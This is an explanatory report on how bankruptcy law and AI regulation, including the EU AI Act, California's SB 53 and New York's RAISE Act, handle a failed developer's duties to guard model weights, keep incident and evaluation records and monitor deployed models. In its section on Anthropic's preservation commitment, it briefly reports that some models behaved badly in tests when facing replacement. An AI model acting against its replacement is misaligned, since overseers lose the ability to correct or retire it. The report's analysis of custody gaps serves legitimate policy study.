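# Who carries safety obligations for an AI model when its developer goes bankrupt

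## What must an AI developer keep doing for its models, and what does bankruptcy change?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to the public or to other businesses. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. A capable model can do harm long after its release, through theft, misuse or a fault that testing missed, so developers have continuing safety duties. Some of these duties come from statute, others from contracts or the developer's own published policies. Fulfilling any of them requires a company with staff and money. Bankruptcy law is for companies that have run out of money, and it mainly governs how what is left is divided among the people they owe. Its rules on debts and property are detailed, but it is much less clear about continuing duties that bring in no income.

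Builder.ai, a London company, used AI to build apps for business customers. In May 2025 a lender, Viola Credit, took $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Currency controls in India tied up the rest, Silicon Canals reported, and the company could not make its payroll. The chief executive told staff that it also owed money to two cloud providers, $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, according to The Stack. The company still had customers, and one person asked on LinkedIn how they would get "their code for completed apps they paid for", The National (2025) reported.

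Builder.ai rented the language models it relied on. If a developer with a powerful model of its own were in the same position, it could no longer pay for the servers that hold the weights, and no one would be reading the logs while people were still using the model.

### The four duties

Weight custody means keeping the weights secure against theft, leaks and unauthorised use, and controlling who receives a copy. Most of the work is ordinary computer security done to a high standard. Engineers encrypt the file and hold the keys, restrict and record access, patch the servers, and cancel the logins of staff who leave. They also track the copies, since a running service keeps one on every group of machines that answers users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the development cost of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars,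 and lists both amateur hackers and nation-states among the likely thieves. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft, but research cited in the report suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, even with security staff in place. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer cannot switch off the systems that other people build on leaked weights, so a leak is permanent.

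Distressed companies have often already cut security spending and personnel, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson. If a developer also stops paying its cloud host, it loses its servers on the host's timetable. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a customer 30 days to reinstate a suspended account and then closes it. The closure becomes permanent after 60 days according to one AWS help page, or 90 according to another AWS guide, and AWS then deletes the contents. During the suspension, the customer cannot delete anything or have AWS's support staff do it, so a developer that wanted to destroy its weights rather than leave them unattended would first have to pay the bill. It might also need the phone or hardware token it uses to log in, which AWS advises customers to keep active until the period after closure ends. A recently dismissed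 administrator may still have that device. These are standard terms, and a large developer will probably have negotiated its own.

A developer keeps an incident log of harmful or dangerous events involving its model and must report the serious ones, often by a deadline. Somebody has to notice that a user extracted weapon instructions or that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, pull the relevant conversations, work out what went wrong, and decide whether the event meets the legal test for a report. This takes an open complaints channel, stored traffic, an engineer who knows the system and usually a lawyer. Storage costs less than the staff. When wages stop, nobody adds to the log, and a regulator who reads it later cannot tell whether a month without entries had no incidents or no staff to record them. Preserving existing records also depends on employees who still have accounts and a reason to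 comply. Builder.ai's general counsel told employees on 8 May 2025 to preserve documents that US prosecutors might want, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025), and within two weeks the company was preparing to file for bankruptcy.

An evaluation record holds the results and methods of the tests that developers run to find a model's dangerous abilities or faults. To be useful to a buyer or a regulator, it must let them repeat the tests, so it has to include the exact version of the model, the prompts, the scoring rules and the tools the model could use. The record costs little to keep, but it must be kept secure because a good account of how testers drew dangerous information out of a model also shows others how to do it. The ability to interpret the record is lost first, since much of what a result means depends on the unwritten knowledge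 of the people who ran the test.

Someone may buy these records. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a market for the chat archives, engineering tickets, and human feedback from model evaluation that failed AI companies leave behind, all of it useful for training new models. A sale preserves a copy of the records, but does not by itself oblige the buyer to answer a regulator's questions about what they contain.

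Monitoring deployed models is probably the most expensive daily duty. Automatic filters check requests and answers in real time, reviewers look at the accounts the filters flag, and someone with authority can block a user, patch the model or withdraw it. This requires computers running constantly and staff working in shifts, so monitoring can fail as soon as the host suspends the developer's account. In *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, on Amazon's help forum, David C explained that a suspended customer cannot reach its data or running machines and that every command it sends to AWS fails, while storage charges continue.

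The lapse matters less if the model goes offline at the same time, because nobody can misuse a model that is not running. It matters more when the service stays up with most of its reviewers gone, or when copies run on a customer's or partner's machines. Withdrawing the model is also difficult. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents, warns that withdrawal can break applications that depend on the model, and recommends offering customers a substitute, such as an earlier model, or compensation. A company that cannot pay its hosts can hardly offer either, and it may depend on revenue from the model it ought to withdraw.

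### How US bankruptcy works

A bankruptcy case begins with a petition, usually filed by the company itself, though creditors can also force a case. A former executive and two contractors pushed Survey Health, an AI health-technology company, into liquidation in Delaware, according to Law360's *AI Healthcare Co. Pushed Into Ch. 7 Amid Ex-Exec Dispute*. Once the petition is filed, the company is called the debtor. Under Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, nearly everything it owned at that moment becomes the estate, which exists for the benefit of its creditors. But an AI company's own code and data may work only with models, datasets and infrastructure that belong to others, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out.

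Under Chapter 11 (reorganisation), the company keeps operating while it negotiates a plan for its debts. Its own managers usually stay on and act as trustee, the person who runs the estate. The chatbot company Character.AI has been in Chapter 11 since 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Many Chapter 11 cases end in a sale of the business, often a free-and-clear sale, which releases the buyer from most claims against the seller. Under Chapter 7 (liquidation), an outside trustee, typically a lawyer or an accountant, takes over, sells the assets and distributes the money. This trustee may run the business only for a limited time and with the court's permission, and may abandon (give up) property that is worth too little or costs too much to keep. The difference matters greatly for the safety duties because Chapter 11 usually leaves someone in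 place who knows the model, while a Chapter 7 trustee starts with a list of assets and may not have the passwords.

The filing also triggers the automatic stay, a freeze on lawsuits, debt collection and seizures against the debtor. Governments can still enforce health and safety law under the police-power exception. Had Builder.ai filed before Viola Credit reached its accounts, the lender would in principle have needed a judge's permission to take the money, to the extent that a US court's power reaches accounts abroad. The stay also protects the servers for a while, because a host generally cannot cut off a debtor over old bills, though it can expect payment for what it supplies after the filing. In Chapter 7, if the trustee has not taken over a service contract within 60 days, the contract counts as rejected and the host can stop performing.

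The estate pays out money in a fixed order. A secured lender is paid first from the property the debtor pledged to it, and can bid its debt instead of cash to buy that property. The lender to the recruiting company Job.com offered $35 million this way (Geoghegan, 2025, *Job.com Hit Ch. 11 After Financial Turmoil, Lender Takeover*). Next come administrative expenses, the costs of running the estate, such as the trustee's fees, wages for work done after the filing and the current cloud bill. Recent unpaid wages (up to a cap) and most taxes follow, then ordinary unsecured creditors, then shareholders. The last groups often get nothing. The standard petition, such as the one the fundraising platform Flipcause (2025) filed, has a box for companies that expect administrative expenses to leave nothing for unsecured creditors.

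If the trustee hires a security engineer to guard the weights after the filing, that engineer is therefore among the first to be paid, unless the lender's collateral accounts for the whole estate. A security contractor with an unpaid invoice from the month before the filing has only a claim, a right to payment that may yield a few cents on the dollar.

Bankruptcy normally discharges, or cancels, the old debts of a person or of a company that reorganises and stays in business. A company that liquidates gets no discharge, whether it does so under Chapter 7 or under a Chapter 11 plan that ends the business, because Congress wanted to prevent a trade in empty corporate shells. A liquidated developer's debts and duties therefore legally survive. A regulator could order the company to secure its weights or hand over its incident log. The order might be valid, but the company would have no employees,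 bank account or servers to carry it out.

### Failing without a bankruptcy court

A failing company can also wind up under state law through an assignment for the benefit of creditors. It transfers everything it owns to an assignee it chooses, who sells the assets and pays the creditors. This is usually quicker, cheaper and less public than bankruptcy. There is no automatic stay, and in some states, including California, no judge supervises the process. In Delaware the Court of Chancery supervises it, but an assignment there can still fail. The financial-software company Creativemass tried one before it filed for Chapter 11 in April 2025, according to ElevenFlo's case summary, *Creativemass*.

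Plain dissolution is simpler still: the directors and shareholders vote to end the company, file a certificate with the state, and are supposed to settle its debts as they wind it up. Dissolution can also follow a bankruptcy. After the travel-technology company Mondee sold its business in Chapter 11, the court dismissed the case in June 2025 and authorised the company to dissolve, according to ElevenFlo. The purchaser's obligations stayed in force, but no operating company remained to meet any obligations the purchaser had not taken on.

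Some companies also stop operating in a country without entering formal insolvency proceedings there. BusinessCloud (2025) reported that two months after Builder.ai's US filing, nobody had appointed an administrator, the British counterpart of a trustee. Around 200 former UK staff could not claim state redundancy support because the Insolvency Service needs a case number from formal proceedings. The company said it was in advanced talks about an administration. If redundancy pay can stall even with 200 people pressing for it, a duty to review flagged conversations will probably go unmet too.

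### Who held what at Builder.ai

Builder.ai's main US holding company, Engineer.ai Corp., entered Chapter 7 in Delaware on 2 June 2025. The group was then the largest AI company to have collapsed since the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). National Law Review listed the holding company's assets at $1 million to $10 million and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, and BusinessCloud (2025) counted more than 200 creditors, including Amazon and Microsoft. The two debts that the chief executive had described to staff total $115 million, which exceeds that range, presumably because other companies in the group owed part of the money. Anyone trying to find out which company in such a group holds a safety duty would have to check each subsidiary.

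Former Builder.ai engineers said in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* that a team of about 15 had built a working code generator, contradicting many news reports that the company's AI, Natasha, was really 700 programmers in India. Builder.ai owned the software that coordinated the steps, a database linking features to reusable blocks of code, and some models for predicting how long a job would take. But OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, so the weights that mattered most stayed with those suppliers and never entered the estate. Builder.ai also had customers' code, its own business records, and a modest set of results from coding tests it had run on each new model from other companies. The cloud hosts owned the machines.

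*AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of debtor. One has refined a supplier's model and holds the refined version subject to the supplier's licence. The other has only a contractual right to access a model that someone else runs, which was largely Builder.ai's position. Either may need the supplier's consent to keep or transfer its rights. Courts in the circuit that includes Delaware apply the "hypothetical test", under which a debtor needs the licensor's consent to keep a licence if the law would require that consent for a transfer, even if the debtor has no plan to transfer it. Morgan Lewis notes that other circuits are more lenient.

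Chafetz and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where the debtor both developed the model and runs the service. In those cases, a single estate would bear all four duties at once. Builder.ai is not a precedent for this situation. The case centred on alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI, and Morgan Lewis judged that it did little to advance the law.

### Valuable weights, costly duties

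The closest older problem is the polluted industrial site whose owner goes bankrupt. Such a site is often worth less than the clean-up will cost, so nobody wants it and the parties fight over who must take it. A trained model, by contrast, may be in high demand. Spencer Fane suggests that a heavily adapted language model can represent tens of millions of dollars in computing and labour and may be the most valuable asset in the estate. A buyer may pay far less than was spent on it, though, because models lose value quickly as newer ones appear. Nobody bids for the duties around the model. A trustee who pays for reviewers or keeps an incident line open spends the creditors' money and gets nothing to sell in return.

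Custody is a partial exception, because creditors have their own reason to keep the weights secure while a sale is in prospect. The law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, if it protects them at all, and Baker Donelson notes that this protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep them secret. A trustee who lets the weights leak may therefore lose the asset. Creditors no longer have this reason once nobody will bid for the model, but an outdated model can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. It then resembles the polluted site, a hazard that creditors gain nothing by containing.

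Model weights are harder to contain than contaminated soil because copying them costs almost nothing. The soil mostly stays where it is, and a regulator can find it. Selling one copy of the weights does not remove the others on backup disks, a partner's servers or a former employee's drive, and each of those is a complete model. Deleting weights is much easier than cleaning up a polluted site, but only for someone who can find every copy and still has access to it. Creditors will probably object to deletion as long as the weights might sell.

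## Which AI rules say what happens when the developer fails?

One sentence in the EU's AI Act deals directly with an AI company's bankruptcy. It covers only documents, excludes general-purpose models, and does not apply until December 2027. Most other rules, and the promises companies have made themselves, were written for companies that are still operating, so what happens to each duty in a bankruptcy depends on whom it binds and how long it lasts. After a sale, a duty on whoever trained the model stays with the original developer, now an empty company, while a duty on whoever offers the model to the public can apply to the buyer.

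### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the person or company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models, the large models that other products build on.

The European Union's AI Act mentions bankruptcy in its rules for high-risk systems. *Article 18* requires a provider to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market, including the technical documentation, quality management records, and the decisions of any outside body that inspected the system. If the provider or its authorised representative "goes bankrupt or ceases its activity" before the ten years are over, Article 18(2) requires the member state where that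 company is established to set the conditions under which the documents stay available.

The duty to make arrangements therefore falls on a government, which will still exist after the bankruptcy, but Article 18 leaves the arrangements to national law. A member state could order the insolvency administrator to deposit the files with a regulator, or pay for a public archive. Article 18 does not specify who pays, and an administrator with no money will not store files for ten years unless someone else covers the cost.

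The list of documents is also narrow. Technical documentation for a high-risk system includes test reports, so part of the evaluation record would survive, but the list omits the weights and reports of particular incidents. Providers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing, a law firm. An authority investigating a failed company a year later might therefore find complete technical documentation but no record of what the system did.

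None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason the Parliament and Council gave for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and inspection bodies the Act requires. Those governments have probably made little progress on rules for archiving a bankrupt company's files, and the new dates give them little reason to hurry.

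The Omnibus also limits which systems Article 18 covers. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030. If the provider of a recruitment tool went bankrupt in 2026 and nobody altered the tool afterwards, Article 18(2) would never protect its documents.

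A buyer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can become its provider under Article 25 of the Act. The original provider must then cooperate by supplying information and technical access. The Omnibus made failure to cooperate punishable by fines, but a company with no staff can hardly supply either. Insolvency law determines whether anyone could collect the fine.

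### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers under it since August 2026. Providers must write technical documentation that includes testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them.

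These articles cover all or part of each of the four duties, but none has a counterpart to Article 18(2), so they don't require any member state to keep a failed provider's documentation available.

Developers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If an American developer collapsed, this copy might be the safest part of its evaluation record, because the representative has its own legal duty to keep it. The copy is less safe if the representative is the developer's European subsidiary, which may well fail with the rest of the group. An independent representative would have to keep storing the files after its client stopped paying. The documentation describes the tests and their results, but it does not have to include every prompt and tool needed to repeat the tests.

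The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more exact time limits. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They also agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

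Signatories to the Code undertake to protect a model until they have securely deleted its weights or made them publicly available for download. The duty therefore lasts as long as there are secret weights to protect, which is appropriate because a model can remain dangerous after its owner is gone. But the undertaking binds the company that signed, and a buyer at a bankruptcy sale may not have signed anything. Both ways of ending the duty are also awkward for an insolvent company. Deleting the weights destroys something creditors may want to sell. Publishing them costs almost nothing and would be the worst outcome for a dangerous model, although the Code's separate rules on assessing risk would still apply to the release.

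It is less clear whether a buyer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model than of a high-risk system. A company that buys the weights and relaunches the model under its own name places it on the market, but did not develop the model or have it developed. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few buyers of a distressed model would use that much. A regulator would probably still treat the buyer as the provider, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a model in public use, but the legal text does not make this certain.

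The Omnibus gives the AI Office one tool that might help after a change of owner. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the Office can accept a company's commitments and make them binding on "the operator concerned". It may reopen the case if the facts behind its decision change materially, and the company's insolvency or sale would plausibly count as such a change. The Office could then negotiate with the new owner, but the old commitments would not pass to that owner automatically.

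The gap is larger for models that never reach the market. The European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before release. A developer's most capable model may well be unreleased, and if the company fails before releasing it, the Act requires nobody to guard the weights.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers unreleased models. It created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Act's main requirements are that certain developers publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report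 critical safety incidents.

The custody duty comes from the framework, in which a large developer must describe, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. The developer must then comply with its own description. It must also update the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security, so the strength of the duty depends on what the developer chose to write.

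SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, using the required amount of computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the threshold in the state laws as more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Owning a model's weights does not make someone a frontier developer, so an investment fund that bought a frontier model from a bankrupt developer and had never trained one would not qualify. The fund could offer the model to the public without publishing a framework or reporting an incident to the state.

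Further training might bring the buyer under SB 53. The law's count of the operations used to train a model includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a model that the buyer adjusts slightly is still a frontier model, and California could argue that the buyer has now trained one. But the definition of a developer also refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and a buyer who spends a few days on fine-tuning has used only a tiny fraction of the threshold. On the more natural reading, the buyer remains outside the law.

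Who carries the duties after a sale therefore depends on the buyer and the form of the deal. If a rival laboratory that already counts as a large frontier developer buys the weights, its framework has to cover its frontier models, presumably including the purchased one. If an investor buys the failed company's shares, or the company comes out of Chapter 11 under new owners, the legal person that trained the model still exists and keeps the duties. If a company that has never trained a model buys only the weights, the duties stay with the seller, which may have no staff and may soon dissolve. SB 53 as signed does not mention bankruptcy, dissolution or a change of owner.

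A failing company can also stop being subject to the heavier duties while it still holds the weights. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose a developer takes in $700 million in 2026, files for bankruptcy in February 2027, and takes in $100 million that year. It remains a large developer until the end of 2027 because the test uses 2026 revenue. On 1 January 2028 it loses that status and no longer has to maintain and follow a framework. The delay is useful because logins probably lapse and staff probably leave in the first months of a bankruptcy.

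The test counts the revenue of affiliates, including any company that controls the developer, so a developer with a high-revenue parent still counts as large even if it earns little itself. If a lender cancels the developer's debt in exchange for control, the lender's revenue might count too. A sale to a small independent owner could lower the total.

A company that falls below the threshold is still a frontier developer, so it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a developer below the threshold faces no fine for failing to report.

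SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident creates another difficulty for weight custody, because it covers theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if death or bodily injury results. If a dismissed administrator copied the weights during a liquidation and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not require the company to notify the state. The EU's Code of Practice would require a signatory to report a serious theft within five days.

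SB 53 requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from its published documents to keep the full versions for five years. The law sets no general period for keeping evaluation records or incident logs, and it does not provide for anyone to take the files if the developer closes.

Federal law has not filled these gaps. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Future of Privacy Forum compares with the state laws, would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also apply a revenue threshold to every "frontier developer", not only to large ones. A failing company could therefore fall outside the law entirely if its revenue dropped below the threshold, and would then have no duty under it to report incidents.

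### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it in June 2025, came closer to making the buyer responsible. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none for itself, the recipient would count as the large developer and take on its responsibilities. This would have covered a typical bankruptcy sale, in which the estate sells all its rights in the model, but not a licence or a deal in which the seller kept some of the rights.

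Two other parts of the 2025 text would have dealt with a developer's failure better than SB 53 does. The threshold for a large developer was $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models. A company that lost its revenue would still have been covered, because its past spending would not change. The act also required developers to keep details of their tests and results while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The written safety protocols had to describe the testing procedures in detail and set out protections against unauthorised access, according to National Law Review.

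Amendments in 2026 aligned the act more closely with California's, according to the title of an April 2026 law firm note listed on AI Law Wiki. The amended act uses the $500 million revenue test, so a large developer can now lose its duties in New York, as it can in California, if its revenue falls below that threshold. It is uncertain whether the transfer clause survived. SB 53 has no such clause, and adopting California's definition of a developer would have removed New York's unless the drafters put it back. If the clause did survive, New York is the only one of these jurisdictions with an express rule that transfers a frontier developer's duties to the buyer of the model. Otherwise, a buyer with no history of training is probably outside New York's law as well.

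The question is still hypothetical in December 2026 because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the act expands the powers of the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that fail while the public still depends on them.

### Promises outside statute

The broadest American commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring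 works, hire an external auditor to test it, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

None of the four layers provides for a signatory that fails, and each depends on people the company has to pay or on a working board. In a Chapter 7 case the trustee takes over from the board, so the board's safety committee would have nothing to direct. The external auditor might be the most useful party left, because it would be an outside firm that knew how the controls worked, and a trustee or regulator could consult it after the company's engineers had gone. But the auditor's duties would come from its contract, and it could stop work when the company stopped paying.

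The companies are still setting up these arrangements. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a 4 December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The story lists SpaceX among the companies, while Mascellino lists xAI, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026, before the signing.

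Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A creditor could reasonably ask a bankruptcy court why the estate should spend money on a promise that no one can enforce. The estate's managers would need another reason for the expense, such as protecting the value of the weights or obeying a statute.

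OpenAI made stronger commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when they were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. The plan was to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes and stop a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

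This arrangement has an advantage over the accord in bankruptcy. The foundation is a separate legal person, so it could outlive the corporation, and the attorneys general would still supervise it as a charity. It would have an interest in what became of the weights and could argue for a safe buyer. But its powers mostly come from controlling the corporation. Once the corporation is insolvent, its managers have duties to creditors, and a rule that they must ignore money when deciding about safety would probably be challenged in court. A Chapter 7 trustee would displace the directors altogether. The foundation's shares in the corporation would also lose most of their value just when it might want to pay for custody of the weights itself. The undertakings do not name anyone to take over the weights.

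In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic also promises to write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model, and to preserve the report alongside the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

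Anthropic made the commitment because some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users valued older models, researchers might want to study them, and the company thought it possible that models have interests. These reasons have little to do with insolvency. The commitment is therefore to keep the weights in existence, which is only part of custody, because preserved weights can still be stolen. Anthropic calls the step "small and low-cost", which is true of storing the weights but not of defending them against skilled thieves.

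Anthropic's promise lasts for the company's lifetime, which a Chapter 11 filing alone would not end. Dissolution would end it, and a merger might, depending on which company survived. If Anthropic sold all its assets, it could continue to exist as a shell company while the buyer held the weights without having promised anything. Outsiders also probably have no right to enforce a statement on a website.

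The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objected to the time limit soon after the announcement. He proposed that Anthropic commit to having others hold the weights if the company ended before they were safe to release. This would add the missing custodian, chosen in advance, but the proposal doesn't specify who that would be, who would pay, or who would decide that a model had become safe. It would also rule out deletion, which might be the cheapest way to end the risk from a dangerous model with no buyer.

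The table sets out the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Duty | Source | Person bound | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for ten years | AI Act, Article 18 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Member state must set conditions that keep the documents available |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | AI Act, high-risk rules (same dates) | Provider of a high-risk system | No arrangement for insolvency |
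| Document a general-purpose model and its evaluation | AI Act, general-purpose chapter | Provider; a non-EU provider's representative keeps a copy for ten years | The representative's copy may survive |
| Secure the weights until deletion or publication | EU Code of Practice | Signatory | Nobody named to take over; a buyer may not be a signatory |
| Report serious incidents and keep the records for five years | AI Act and EU Code of Practice | Provider of a systemic-risk model; signatory for the five years | Nobody named to take over |
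| Publish and follow a safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Ends the year after revenue falls to $500 million or less; a buyer that never trained a frontier model is probably not bound |
| Report critical safety incidents | SB 53 | Frontier developer | Continues while the company exists, but without a civil penalty once it is no longer large |
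| Safety framework and incident reports | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Same revenue test as SB 53; uncertain whether duties pass to a buyer of all rights |
| Monitor models, with internal and external checks | White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | No provision for failure and no announced enforcement |
| Put the mission first on safety; allow a committee to stop releases | OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general | OpenAI and its foundation | The foundation may survive, but its control of the company weakens |
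| Preserve the weights and retirement reports | Anthropic's 2025 commitment | Anthropic, voluntarily | Guaranteed only for the company's lifetime |

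## Does a safety duty survive bankruptcy, or does it turn into a debt?

When an AI developer files for bankruptcy, an unfinished safety duty is a claim if money can satisfy it, and whoever is owed the duty waits with the other creditors to be paid. Most courts have held that a duty to stop an ongoing hazard is not a claim, so a company that reorganises under Chapter 11 must still perform it in full. The leading cases concern polluted land, and they fit some AI duties better than others.

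### When a clean-up order becomes a debt

The Bankruptcy Code defines a claim as a right to payment, even one that is disputed or not yet due. It also counts some rights to a court order as claims, but only where breaking the duty "gives rise to a right to payment". The usual example is a contract to sell unique property. A court can order the seller to hand it over, but some states let the seller pay money instead, and the buyer then has a claim. Congress barely explained how the rule applies to orders that protect the public.

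William Kovacs ran Chem-Dyne, one of several businesses operating a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. The state sued over polluted water and dead fish, and in 1979 Kovacs signed a settlement that required him and the companies to stop polluting, bring in no more industrial waste, remove specified wastes and pay $75,000 for the harm to wildlife. They did not comply. Ohio then had a state court appoint a receiver, who took over the defendants' assets and the site to clean up the waste. Before the receiver had finished, Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy, and Ohio tried to collect from his future income.

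In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an order requiring Kovacs to clean up a site had become a debt, which bankruptcy could cancel. Kovacs could no longer do the work because a receiver had taken control of the site and his assets. Ohio's lawyer conceded that, once the receiver was in place, the state wanted only money from Kovacs. The state could instead have prosecuted him or asked a court to hold him in contempt.

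The justices kept the decision narrow and did not decide what would have happened if Kovacs had filed for bankruptcy before the receiver took over. They left the ban on further pollution in force, and wrote that anyone in possession of the site, including a later buyer, must obey Ohio's environmental laws. An AI regulator could repeat Ohio's mistake by having a receiver seize a failing developer's servers and then pursuing the company for the cost.

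### Hazards that have not stopped

LTV, a steel, aerospace and energy group, filed for Chapter 11 in 1986. Its list of liabilities included 24 pages of possible claims by environmental officials, with no details. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already incurred about $32 million in costs at 14 sites and expected more. LTV wanted its reorganisation to cancel every environmental liability from its conduct before the filing.

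Under the federal Superfund law, the EPA could order a polluter to clean up, or do the work itself and sue for the cost. Judge Newman (1991) held in *In re Chateaugay Corporation* that this right to sue turns many clean-up costs into claims, which bankruptcy can discharge, including costs the EPA had not yet paid. But the EPA had no authority to accept money and let pollution continue, so an order that "to any extent ends or ameliorates continued pollution" is not a claim, even if it also makes the company remove old waste. An order to remove sealed drums that aren't leaking is a claim, provided the EPA could have removed them and billed the company, but a duty to deal with waste seeping into a water supply survives the bankruptcy. Newman expected most environmental orders to survive under this test.

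He also described a harder case, which he did not have to decide. A company has built 10,000 bridges and can predict that one of them will fail and kill ten people, but it goes bankrupt before that happens. The question is whether those ten people already have claims, when nobody can identify them or tell them to file. People whom a stolen model might harm years later are in much the same position, which is a reason to make the estate prevent the theft rather than rely on compensation.

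Two law professors, Douglas Baird and Thomas Jackson, had proposed a simpler test, based on whether the duty would end if the company stopped operating. A duty to stop burning dirty fuel would end, so they thought a bankrupt company should obey it like any other company. Waste already in the ground would remain, so they would have treated the duty to remove it as a debt. Newman objected that an order to clean up a leaking site both stops ongoing pollution and removes old waste, and that Congress had not written this test into the Code. Under their test, a bankrupt AI developer would still have to monitor a live service, because that duty ends when the service does, but its duties over a stored copy of the weights would be treated as debts, because the copy remains after the company closes.

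Torwico Electronics, a New Jersey manufacturer, left a rented site in 1985 and filed for Chapter 11 in 1989. Three months after the filing, state inspectors found a hidden pit there containing hazardous waste that was apparently seeping into local waters. The state missed the court's deadline for filing claims, then ordered Torwico to produce a plan for closing the pit. If the order counted as a claim, the state could no longer enforce it because it had missed the deadline.

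Judge Stapleton (1993), in *In re Torwico Electronics, Inc*, ruled for the state. Torwico argued that it had not occupied the site for years, but Stapleton answered that its obligations "run with the waste". New Jersey might have been able to close the pit itself and recover the cost under other statutes, but that did not matter because it had issued this order under provisions that gave it no such option. The decision binds bankruptcy courts in Delaware, where Builder.ai filed. It is also the most useful of these cases for model weights, since copies may be on machines the developer does not own.

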